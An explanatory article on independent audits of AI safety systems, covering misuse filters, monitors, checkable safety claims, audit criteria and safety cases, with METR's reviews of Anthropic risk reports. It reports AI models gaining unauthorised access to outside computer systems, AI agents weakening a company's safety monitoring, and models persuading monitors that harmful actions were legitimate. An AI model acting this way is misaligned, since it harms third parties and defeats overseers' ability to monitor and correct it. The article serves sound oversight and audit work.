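# Independent audits of AI safety systems: how safety claims are verified and what makes a system auditable

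## What an independent audit of an AI safety system is

An independent audit of an AI safety system is a systematic examination by a qualified outside party. The auditor gathers evidence about a measure intended to prevent harm from AI, compares the findings with criteria set in advance, and states a conclusion. Companies that build AI systems make many claims about such measures, such as that a filter stops dangerous requests or that a monitor would detect an AI program misbehaving. Customers, insurers and regulators mostly cannot check these claims themselves. An audit is meant to give them assurance, which is justified confidence in such a claim.

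Independent AI auditing is new. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there was not yet a standard for what a rigorous AI audit involves. Six companies have nevertheless promised the White House that they will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the first state laws on these audits.

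### Safety systems

A safety system is any technical or organisational measure meant to keep an AI system from causing harm. The most familiar kind is the misuse filter. It checks users' requests and the AI model's answers, and blocks or flags exchanges that look dangerous, such as a request for help breaking into a company's network. The filter is often a smaller AI model that scores each conversation and acts when the score passes a threshold the developer chose.

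A monitor does a similar job for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own by running commands, editing files or operating other software. Because the danger lies more in what an agent does than in what it writes, the monitor checks the agent's actions and alerts a person or stops the agent when something looks wrong. Some monitors work while the agent is acting. Others review the record afterwards, which may be too late to prevent the first harm but can still help prevent later ones.

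In a release check, staff test a new model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before anyone uses it, and someone with the authority to block the release decides whether to approve it. Much of this safety system consists of people and procedures, so an auditor may spend more time on meeting minutes and approval emails than on code.

A large developer typically runs several safety systems at once. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues in its *Risk Report* (2026) that risk is low. The report covers classifiers that block actions, automated monitoring of the company's internal use of its models, and a review before a model goes into internal use. The review happens this early because a model can do harm without being released to the public.

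### An example: the misuse filter

In an invented example, a developer offers an AI assistant to the public. A misuse filter screens 10 million conversations a month for requests to help with cyberattacks. Of those conversations, 100 are truly harmful. The filter flags 5,000 conversations, including 80 of the harmful ones, and misses the other 20.

| | Truly harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
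| Flagged | 80 | 4,920 | 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,994,980 | 9,995,000 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

The developer claims that the filter misses at most 1 in 100 harmful conversations. It missed 20 of the 100 harmful conversations in the month, so its true miss rate is twenty times the claimed limit.

The developer may be honest and still not know the filter's miss rate. Its staff can read all 5,000 flagged conversations and find the 80 real requests for help with an attack among 4,920 false alarms. But the 20 requests that got through are unmarked among the nearly 10 million conversations that the filter let pass, roughly one in every 500,000. Calculating the miss rate requires the whole left-hand column of the table, which nobody has in practice. A developer or an auditor would have to estimate even the total of 100 real requests.

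A safety claim is a statement about a safety system that evidence could show to be false, such as "The filter misses at most 1 in 100." A developer's assurance that it takes misuse seriously is not a safety claim, because it is hard to imagine an auditor finding anything that would refute it.

### The three parties

An audit involves a developer who builds the AI system and makes the safety claim, an auditor who examines the claim, and those who rely on the result. This last group, which might include a hospital choosing an AI supplier or an insurer setting a premium, may never meet the developer or the auditor. Without them, the work would be consultancy, in which an outside expert helps the developer improve the system and nobody else learns anything.

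These people want different things from an audit. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for audits of the companies with the most capable AI, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) expect insurers to use the results to tell safer developers from riskier ones, and business customers to rely on them instead of technical investigations that few could carry out alone. Governments could use them to check whether companies obey the law. The developer also benefits, because it may learn of a fault before it causes an incident, and a good result helps it sell to cautious buyers. The developer often chooses and pays the auditor, even though the auditor's work is meant to benefit others, and much of the dispute over AI audits comes from this arrangement.

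For most of the field's short history, people who rely on AI safety claims have had no independent auditor. In January 2026, Kahn (2026) wrote in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that consumers, businesses and governments have to trust what AI companies say about their own tests. Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI policy researcher whose new institute the article covered, contrasted this with buying a vacuum cleaner, where the buyer can assume that an independent laboratory has tested the battery against a strict standard so that it will not catch fire.

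### Audits and their neighbours

Bogen (2025) observed in *Assessing AI* that people in the field often use "audit", "evaluation", "red-teaming" and "assurance" interchangeably. This loose usage causes practical problems. Red-teaming means attacking an AI system to find its faults. Some organisations do it to discover unforeseen harms, which requires a varied group of testers who are free to test as they like. Others do it to check whether a particular safeguard withstands attack, which may require specialists and a fixed test protocol. A customer who hears only that a developer has "red-teamed" its filter cannot tell which kind of testing the developer did.

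Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as any activity that measures or describes the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it, and verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true. Suppose a tester could somehow establish that the filter catches 80 of the 100 harmful conversations. That would be an evaluation, which measures the filter's performance but doesn't determine whether it is good enough. Comparing the result with the developer's claim, and finding the claim false, would be verification.

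An audit can contain both, but it is defined by the systematic process around them, in which a qualified party uses evidence to reach a stated conclusion about whether a claim is accurate or whether the developer meets a standard. The criterion for that conclusion has to be set before testing starts. Bogen recommends that evaluators define beforehand which results would be acceptable and which would cause concern. Otherwise, a developer and a friendly auditor could see a catch rate of 80 in 100, then set the passing threshold at 75 and report a success.

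An auditor can judge a system against the developer's own claim, but using that claim alone would reward companies for claiming little. Brundage and colleagues imagine a company that claims only to have thought about safety before release. An auditor could verify this, and the public would be no better off. They therefore want auditors to apply outside standards and good industry practice as well. They also want audits to cover the whole company, including its defences against theft and its internal use of AI, because an auditor who examines one component in isolation may misjudge the overall risk. For example, an excellent filter on the public assistant achieves little if attackers can reach the same model by an unfiltered route. An audit of a single safety system is smaller in scope, and its conclusion covers only that system.

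Internal audit is a company's examination of itself, usually by a department with some independence from the teams that build the products. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) point out in *Can AI be Auditable?* that staff can examine code and training data and correct faults during development, whereas an outside audit after release may come too late to prevent some of the harm. Outsiders still put little trust in internal audits, partly because companies conduct them in different ways and rarely publish the results. Brundage and colleagues hold that internal audit alone is not independent enough to give credible assurance. Bogen sees more value in self-assessment, since people with privileged access can be thorough and leave documents that an outsider can use later. These views differ less than they seem to. The invented developer's internal auditors might well discover the 20 missed conversations,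 which would help the developer, but the hospital would still have only the company's word for it.

Certification is a formal statement that a system or an organisation meets a set of requirements. It normally rests on an audit or similar examination, and it reduces the result to yes or no. In the European Union, for example, independent organisations called notified bodies assess certain high-risk AI systems against the requirements of the AI Act, as Verma and colleagues describe. A certificate is easy to understand but can quickly go out of date, because a developer may change its filter's threshold soon after receiving one. Brundage and colleagues propose that every certification state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings, and that a material change to any of these trigger a downgrade or review.

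An audit is possible only if the developer has prepared for it. A system is auditable when an outsider has the records, access and stable definitions needed to verify claims about it. Verma and colleagues distinguish auditability from transparency, the availability of information about a system, and from explainability, the degree to which people can understand how the system reaches its decisions. Both help an auditor, but auditability does not strictly require either. Even if nobody understands why the filter scores a given conversation as it does, an auditor can verify its miss rate if the developer keeps good logs and lets the auditor run test cases. But if a developer publishes all of the filter's code and keeps no record of which version ran in March, no one can verify a claim about how the filter behaved that month.

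### Why public information is not enough

Developers can't easily publish all their evidence for everyone to judge, partly because many of the details are confidential, often for good reason. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two grounds for withholding safety information: some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. For example, a full account of the filter's rules, published with the 20 missed conversations, would show people how to get past the filter and expose users' private conversations.

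According to Brundage and colleagues, public information rarely shows the precise conditions of a test, or whether the developer softened or withheld bad results.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent part of 2026 examining how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, with extensive access to non-public data. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely state their highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it did so to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers can therefore learn what METR concluded and roughly what is missing, but they cannot retrace its reasoning.

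The other obstacle is expertise, which publishing more would not supply. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure what to make of it. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It takes a specialist to see that both statements can be true and that the second one matters. Even specialists need more than documents. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors primarily need access to people, so an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none.

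Outside scrutiny also varies widely in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it did not, and it redacted nothing. Such a review can expose a weak argument, but establishing whether the report's facts are right would take tests and records that the reviewers did not have. The work and access an auditor needs therefore depend on the audit's level of assurance, which is how much confidence it is designed to give.

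### The steps of an audit

Brundage and colleagues outline a standard process that begins with scoping and access, moves on to gathering and analysing evidence, and continues after the report with monitoring. For a single safety system such as the filter, the steps come in roughly this order:

1. The developer states its safety claim in terms that evidence could contradict.
2. The developer and the auditor agree on the scope, the criterion and the level of assurance, and write them into a contract.
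3. The developer hands over records and gives the auditor access to the safety system and to the staff who run it.
4. The auditor checks that the safety system exists and is running.
5. The auditor tests whether the safety system works, both by repeating the developer's own tests and by devising new ones.
6. The auditor confirms that the system it tested matches the deployed configuration, the exact combination of model, instructions, filters, thresholds and tools that users are getting.
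7. The developer reads a draft and may correct factual errors, but has no say over the conclusion.
8. The auditor reports the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusion and the reasoning, with a redacted or summarised version for the public where details must stay confidential.
9. The auditor reviews or withdraws the conclusion when the system changes enough to undermine it.
10. An oversight body checks the auditor's independence, competence and work.

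## Why proof that a safety system is running does not show that it works

A safety system can run without a fault for a year and still fail at its purpose, so an auditor checks separately whether the system is running and whether it works. Operating evidence, such as logs, version histories and alert counts, shows that the system exists and is running. Developers have plenty of it because computers generate most of it automatically. Effectiveness evidence shows that the system achieves what its developer built it to achieve, and collecting it takes deliberate work, such as sending known harmful requests through a filter and counting how many get past it.

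The developer of the invented misuse filter could show an auditor accurate records that the filter ran every minute of the month, screened all 10 million conversations and correctly flagged 80 requests for help with cyberattacks. But the filter also missed 20 of that month's 100 harmful conversations, or one in five. The records would be the same if it had missed none, or 500. The developer claims that the filter misses at most 1 in 100 harmful conversations. With 80 correct flags, the month's results could fit that claim only if the filter had missed nothing, because even one miss would be 1 in 81.

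### Six questions about a safety system

A running filter reduces harm only if several separate claims are also true. An auditor can test them by asking six questions in order.

| Question | Evidence that helps to answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the system exist? | Code, design documents, a demonstration |
| Is it switched on? | Uptime logs and settings for the whole period |
| Does it see all the activity it should? | A list of every route to the model, with traffic counts to compare against the system's own |
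| Does it catch what it should? | Tests with known harmful cases, expert reading of activity that it did not flag |
| Does anyone act on what it catches? | Case records from the alert to the decision, response times, staff interviews |
| Does risk fall as claimed? | Incident records, an estimate of the harm that would occur without the system |

The easiest thing to establish is that a safety system exists. The auditor reads the code and watches the system handle a test case, which rules out a monitor that appears in a policy document but was never finished. A system that exists may still be switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were designed to be isolated, and the models' instructions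 described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet.

Settings can also change after someone has checked them. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. A demonstration shows only that a system was running at the time, so an auditor needs records for the whole period the claim covers.

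A safety system can be running and still miss some of the activity it is meant to check. Anthropic first released models with classifiers that block help with making biological weapons in May 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations with the models until April 2026. The company disclosed the eleven-month gap in its August risk report. An uptime log for the classifiers would probably have looked normal throughout, because such a log covers only the traffic that reaches them. To find such a gap, an auditor has to list all the ways people can reach the model and compare the total number of conversations with the number the filter processed.

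A search for past failures can also work correctly on the records it is given and still miss failures in records it never received. Anthropic found three of its four break-ins by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The AI agent it had used to find the relevant transcripts missed a set of them, which staff came across in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. That set contained the fourth break-in, from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first automated pass selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

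A safety system can process every conversation and still fail to flag the ones it should. The invented filter processed all 20 conversations it missed, but scored each below its threshold. Deliberate attacks are a harder test than ordinary traffic. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the monitoring and security systems that Anthropic uses for its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Counting the alerts those systems had raised would not have revealed them.

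Flagging a harmful conversation achieves little if nobody follows it up. The invented filter raises about 61 false alarms for every real one. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each flag, a month's 5,000 flags take about 417 hours, which is full-time work for two or three people. A single reviewer will leave most flags unread, or read them so hastily that real attacks are dismissed along with the false alarms. Automatic blocking helps, but a blocked user can reword the request and keep trying until someone looks at the account. An auditor can sample past flags and trace what happened to each, including how long it waited. For monitors that review an agent's actions afterwards, the length of the wait determines whether anyone can still limit the damage.

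Even if the developer acts promptly on every flag, the risk may barely fall. Blocked users can switch to another company's assistant. The 80 conversations the filter caught may have come mostly from amateurs, while the 20 it missed included the few people able to carry out a serious attack. To show that the filter reduced risk, the developer has to compare actual harm with the harm that would have occurred without the filter, which nobody can observe directly. If the model is too weak to give an attacker useful help, risk is low with or without the filter, and a year without incidents can be mistaken for proof that the filter works well.

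### Auditing the process and auditing the system

Many audits examine how a company manages its AI but do not test how any particular system behaves. The best-known standard for these audits, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for a company's governance structures, policies, risk management and documentation, and a company that meets them can obtain a certificate. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, argues that such a certificate does not cover what most people want to know. A company can have excellent paperwork and still use a hiring model that produces biased results, and an audit of its management system will not catch the bias. The developer of the invented filter could likewise name a responsible manager, record its reasons for choosing the threshold and review the filter every quarter, and the filter would still miss one harmful conversation in five.

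Brown's firm, BABL AI, sells audits and stands to gain if customers want more technical ones. However, the distinction between management and technical audits does not depend on Brown's word, because the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 concern the organisation. An auditor can complete a management audit without access to the filter or a set of known harmful requests, but needs both to test the filter's miss rate.

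The case for process audits is that a technical test covers one version of a system at one time, while a sound procedure for testing every new version before release will also cover the next one. Process audits can also check things that no software test can, such as whether reviewers have enough time and whether anyone has the authority to stop a release. A gap like the one in Anthropic's contractor traffic is partly a failure of process, because someone has to be responsible for knowing every route to the model. Brundage and colleagues want periodic deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, combined with automated monitoring of those that change quickly. Brown also wants both kinds of audit, for different purposes.

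In practice, process audits have been easier to carry out. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to undergo independent audits, including of the algorithms that recommend and moderate content. Brown recounts that most of the requirements were procedural, such as whether a platform had a risk management process and followed its own policies, and that the large accounting firms could handle these. The firms struggled to assess how the algorithms behaved because there were hardly any criteria for doing so, and each firm had to develop its own from the text of the law. A reader who sees that a platform has passed an audit may therefore assume that someone tested its algorithms, when the auditor mostly examined its procedures.

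### METR's review of Anthropic's case on misalignment

Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" was low as of 15 July. The Next Web noted that the company had rated this risk very low in February.

Anthropic built the conclusion from eight claims. Some concern what the models can do: they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the skills needed to cause harm without anyone noticing. Others concern what the models are inclined to do, for example that they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that runs through all their behaviour and that the company has missed. Anthropic also claims that its safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment that it knows about or that appears only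 in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent it if the misalignment is unknown and pervasive. Risk could therefore be low because the models can't do great harm, because they aren't inclined to, or because the safeguards would stop them. Evidence for either of the first two would not show that the safeguards work.

Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed this argument for METR in October 2026. They had Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, including passages the company had removed from the public one. They did not have the much wider access that Anthropic announced five days before their review appeared, because the company had engaged them before the announcement. After feedback from Anthropic, they made minor wording changes and improved the method of an experiment, but changed none of their conclusions.

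METR's evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to the safeguards or the training meant to align the models. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk if there had been one.

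The reason for the conclusion affects how long it will last. Safeguards that have been shown to work might also protect people from the next model. But a conclusion that rests on limited capabilities gets weaker with each more capable model, even if the company keeps all its monitors running as before.

Anthropic had tested covert capabilities with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks. The reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, thought it a poor measure of the ability to evade the company's monitoring of internal use, because it left out tactics such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action is legitimate. Models later used such tactics in real incidents. Some of these incidents were also examples of the severe, context-dependent misalignment that Anthropic had argued was unlikely, and the reviewers thought this cast doubt on its whole argument.

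The passages withheld from the public version included real examples of worrying behaviour by models and how the monitoring responded to each. After reading them, the reviewers thought that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and that the risk was higher on two of the pathways by which models might sabotage safety-relevant research. They recommended that Anthropic publish four of the withheld pieces of information. Someone who read only the public report would have overestimated the monitors and, without the examples, could not have judged by how much.

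The reviewers' main recommendation was end-to-end red-teaming of the monitoring, which can show in one exercise whether the monitor detects a harmful action, identifies it as harmful and triggers a response. They also asked Anthropic to add a missing danger to its list: AI might undermine the company's decisions about safety. Anthropic had already acknowledged some of these concerns in the limitations of its risk report, which said that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believed, and that some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expected.

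### What an independent party adds

A developer decides which tests to run and which results to report. Even an honest developer tends to look where it expects to find something, and readers can't tell what it left out. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria instead of only confirming the company's. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to sabotage its users or developers. It used non-public material from the company, along with its own measurements of how long a task the model could complete and early results from its own unreleased tests. It agreed that the risk was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak. Part of its confidence came from the public having used the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence about the outcome but little evidence about whether any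 particular safeguard worked.

An outsider may also interpret the developer's evidence differently. If the hypothetical filter's correct flags fell from 80 to 40 in a month, its developer might report that attackers were giving up. An auditor would ask whether attackers had learned to phrase their requests in ways the filter misses.

METR (2026) raised similar concerns in a review published in May. Anthropic had cited a survey about the use of Claude Opus 4.6 in arguing that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research and development in any field. METR replied that the survey offered little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and badly framed, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".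 METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before fully automating it.

METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but for different reasons. Since the model's release, METR's own tests had indicated that the model could not do research and development in key fields, and there were no public reports of it automating any of them. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. A summary that recorded only whether the two organisations agreed would have left out METR's assessment of that evidence, which was the useful part of the review.

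The last benefit of an outside auditor is credibility with people who cannot check the system themselves, such as a hospital choosing an AI supplier. The auditor is more believable if it has no stake in the result and if readers know what it saw and who controlled the text of its report. METR publishes both details with its reviews, so readers know they must take more on trust in its heavily redacted assessment of AI research at Anthropic than in the October review.

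### If insiders know more, what can outsiders contribute?

The usual objection is that a company's staff know the system far better than an outside auditor could. They built it, have seen it fail, and can look up in minutes what an auditor needs weeks to request. An auditor who depends on what the staff say is only endorsing the company's own account, including any false statements in it.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied unredacted and redacted drafts of its report, along with other material. METR acknowledged that it had to take many of Anthropic's claims on good faith, and that its own review practices at the time would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. In July 2026 SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, reviewed Anthropic's claims about chemical and biological weapons. According to 春夏冬,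 SecureBio received the unedited report and 110 pages of further material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 questions over two months. SecureBio agreed with Anthropic's assessment, and METR has agreed with the overall risk rating in each of its 2026 reviews. A sceptic could fairly ask whether these reviewers would have noticed if Anthropic's answers had been wrong.

Brundage and colleagues accept that audits which give less assurance rely more on information from the company. In their scheme, only the highest of four assurance levels can rule out serious deception by the company, and they say that neither of the top two is feasible yet. So no current audit of a leading AI developer is certain to expose a company that is determined to lie.

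But a review can be useful even if the reviewer takes every fact on trust, because correct facts may still not support the conclusion. METR found the miscounted survey answer and the weak inferences in material from Anthropic. Jurkovic and colleagues had no data on the monitors beyond the company's internal report, and it gave them a lower opinion of the monitors than the public version would have. Anthropic's staff knew more than the reviewers in both cases, but they had published a wrong count in the first and, in the second, relied on a benchmark more than the reviewers thought was justified.

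The fourth break-in is weaker evidence for the value of outside review than it first appears. Anthropic's staff found it, not METR, and they might have come across the missing transcripts later without any outside review. Still, the company's own search had missed those transcripts, and staff found them when they had to collect a complete set for someone else.

Anthropic wrote in October 2026 that it aims to narrow the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems, and it has begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to 春夏冬, six METR staff now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment team. This answers much of the objection that outsiders know too little, although the company still chooses a few categories of information to withhold.

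## Writing a safety claim that an auditor can check

An auditor cannot verify a claim that is too vague for evidence to contradict, even with every record the company holds. For example, a developer might claim, "Our filter prevents misuse for cyberattacks." If the auditor finds 20 requests that the filter missed, the developer can reply that "prevents" never meant "catches everything". The developer can also dismiss evidence of a real attack by saying that the attacker would have managed without the assistant.

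Calls for better claims predate most AI auditing. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), written by a large group of researchers led by Miles Brundage, argued that developers would have to earn trust by making verifiable claims, and proposed outside audits as one way to check them.

### The parts of a checkable claim

A checkable claim has seven parts. The developer of the hypothetical filter can add them one at a time, and each removes a way to explain away an unwelcome result.

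| Part | What the developer writes | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The filter flags harmful conversations | Crediting the filter with a quiet year, or with the model's own refusals |
| Threshold | It misses at most 1 in 100 of them | Calling a catch rate of 80 in 100 a success |
| Class of cases | Requests for practical help to break into, damage or steal data from a computer system without the owner's permission | Deciding after the test that a missed request was harmless |
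| Deployed configuration | Model 4.2, filter 7, flagging at a score of 0.8, no tools | Testing a stricter filter than users get |
| Conditions of use | Public website and app, every supported language, disguised requests included | Counting only plainly worded requests in English |
| Period | 1 to 31 March | Choosing the best week, or quoting the result a year later |
| Event that would make it false | The filter misses 16 or more of 1,000 harmful conversations that the auditor sends during the month | Arguing about what counts as failure once the result is in |

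The full claim reads: "From 1 to 31 March, on the public website and app, filter 7 (used with model 4.2, without tools, and flagging at a score of 0.8) misses at most 1 in 100 conversations in which a user seeks practical help to break into, damage or steal data from a computer system without the owner's permission. This includes conversations in every supported language and disguised requests. The claim is false if the filter misses 16 or more of 1,000 such conversations that the auditor sends during the month."

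The hardest part of a safety claim to write is the class of cases it covers. Security staff ask how to break into systems so that they can defend them, and their requests may match an attacker's word for word. Whether the claim covers a request depends on whether the system's owner gave permission, which the conversation rarely proves. The developer and the auditor therefore need a written rule for doubtful cases, such as counting a request as harmful unless the user gives some evidence of permission.

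The threshold of 16 misses allows for chance. A filter that exactly met the limit would miss about 10 of the 1,000 conversations on average, but about one time in twenty it would miss 16 or more. The invented filter, which misses one in five, would miss about 200 and clearly fail. A filter that missed 1 in 80 would exceed the limit but still pass this test about four times in five. Passing therefore doesn't prove the claim, and the two sides also have to agree on how sure they want to be.

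### When a criterion is suitable

A precise criterion can still be a bad one. Accountants face this problem when they audit things other than financial accounts, such as a company's contribution to sustainable development. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) publishes the standard for that work, *Assurance Engagements Other Than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (ISAE 3000), in force since December 2015. Under ISAE 3000, suitable criteria have five characteristics: relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and understandability.

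A criterion is relevant if its result helps the people who rely on the audit make decisions. For example, an insurer can use the filter's miss rate to set the developer's premium, but can do little with the number of alerts the filter raised.

Completeness means leaving out nothing that could reasonably be expected to change such a decision. The filter's claim is incomplete because it sets no limit on false alarms. A filter that flagged all 10 million conversations would miss nothing and so meet the existing limit, but it would give reviewers more work than they could possibly do. The developer needs a second limit, for example that the filter flags at most 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations. The invented filter would meet this limit, since its 4,920 false alarms come to about 1 in 2,000.

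ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, considers criteria reliable if they allow "similarly qualified practitioners" to reach reasonably consistent results. Suppose one auditor counts all 100 conversations as harmful, while another judges 15 of the 20 missed ones to be legitimate security research. The first finds a miss rate of 1 in 5, and the second finds 5 in 85, or 1 in 17. Both rates are far over the limit, but with a better filter, the choice of auditor could determine whether the rate exceeds it.

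A neutral criterion is free from bias. The developer's criterion would not be neutral if it limited the claim to the attack methods used to train the filter, even if it described them exactly. An understandable criterion is clear to its readers, who might otherwise take "1 in 100" to mean 1 in 100 of all conversations, which would be 100,000 misses a month instead of the one the claim allows.

Vague descriptions of expectations are not suitable criteria under the standard, and the people relying on the audit must be able to see the criteria. If the developer can't provide suitable criteria, the auditor must refuse to take the work on as an assurance engagement unless a law requires it. An auditor who discovers later that the criteria are unsuitable and continues the work must qualify the conclusion, make it adverse or decline to give one.

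AI auditors often lack suitable criteria to audit against. A joint report by the American and Canadian accountancy bodies named this as one of the more prominent obstacles to auditing AI, according to Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*. Without criteria, readers can interpret any conclusion as they like. In Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Danielle Supkis Cheek of the software company Caseware describes a preliminary stage, which she calls "scope negotiation", in which the vendor works out which risks it is trying to reduce. This later helps determine the criteria, so the company under audit has a say in what the auditor will look for.

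### The developer's claim or the auditor's question

Under ISAE 3000, the developer can measure its own filter against the criteria and have the auditor check whether the result is right (an attestation engagement), or the auditor can do the measuring (a direct engagement). *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, similarly distinguishes between confirming a developer's assessment and testing the system by methods the assessor chooses.

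A developer that states a claim in its own words is committed to it and can't complain afterwards that the auditor tested the wrong thing. The developer also remains responsible for supporting the claim. ISAE 3000 requires whoever makes a measurement to have a reasonable basis for it, and expecting an audit doesn't replace that basis. Working within the developer's methods also lets an outside assessor see where those methods consistently overstate or understate a risk. According to the Frontier Model Forum, assessors who repeat a developer's tests often discover subtle problems, such as a biased scoring method or results that change with small differences in wording.

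If auditors only confirm a developer's claims, the developer can choose claims it expects them to confirm. An auditor who decides what to test can look for weak points, and may think of attacks that the developer's staff never considered. But assessors design their tests differently, so a developer that fails one auditor's test might have passed another's. The Forum points out that the lack of technical standards makes results hard to compare. Its members suggest confirmation alone for models far from dangerous capabilities, and both kinds of assessment for models near them. These companies have an interest in keeping audits narrow, but their suggestion is reasonable when everyone agrees how far a model is from dangerous capabilities.

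Generating facts and analysing evidence may suit different organisations. In *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood, doubts that one organisation should do both, because the skills differ. METR's three-week attack on Anthropic's monitors generated facts, while its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports analysed evidence. Buck expects outsiders to generate only a small part of the facts that matter to a risk assessment. If so, most audits will continue to depend on what developers choose to measure, and the wording of developers' claims will matter even more.

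The people who rely on the audit could also choose the criterion. Under ISAE 3000, an engagement is more likely to have a rational purpose if they helped select the criterion. An insurer could set the limit of 1 in 100, and the developer could write a claim to meet it. The auditor could add a question they had both missed, such as how long flagged conversations wait for a reviewer.

### Safety cases

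A developer that claims low risk, and not just a low miss rate, needs a chain of claims. Engineers call such a chain, when written down, a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, follows the UK Ministry of Defence in defining a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reports that adopters of the method include carmakers, healthcare organisations and builders of high-rise housing.

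A safety case starts with a top claim. An argument breaks this claim down into smaller ones, and evidence supports the smallest of them. Good cases also record defeaters, which are doubts that would invalidate a step in the argument if they proved correct. In a small safety case for the invented filter, the top claim would be that the filter misses at most 1 in 100 harmful conversations in March, and four smaller claims would support it.

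| Smaller claim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The test conversations resemble real requests for help with cyberattacks | Experts' notes on how they wrote each one, past cases for comparison | Attackers use tricks the experts have not seen |
| The filter missed few enough of them | Test logs, scoring rules | The developer had trained the filter on the same conversations |
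| Users had the tested filter all month | Records of versions and settings | Someone raised the flagging score on 12 March |
| Every conversation on the public assistant passed through the filter | Traffic counts from the assistant and the filter | An old phone app bypassed the filter |

According to the argument, the test result carries over to real traffic if all four claims hold. If any of them is false, the top claim is unsupported, although it might still be true. Suppose the developer had built its test from harmful conversations that the filter flagged in earlier months. The filter would catch nearly all of them again, and the test logs would be accurate. But the test would contain none of the kinds of request that the filter misses, so the first claim would be false. An auditor who only repeated the test would not discover this, because the filter would get the same excellent score.

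Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, worked out a much larger case for a hypothetical assistant. Their top claim is that the expected harm from misuse stays below a limit. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and a paid team tries to get answers past the safeguards while the developer records how long this takes. The developer then uses a mathematical model to estimate from these times how many people would give up, and how much more harm the rest would cause than if the assistant did not exist. The developer repeats the tests after release and commits to correcting any rise in risk before the limit is reached, which the example allows a month for.

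The written case states assumptions that a single miss rate would leave out. Clymer and colleagues have to claim that their paid attackers are on average more capable than real novices, whom they define as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. They also claim that the assistant adds no risk of this kind except by helping such novices. An auditor could refute that claim by finding a skilled group using the assistant, even if every test result were correct.

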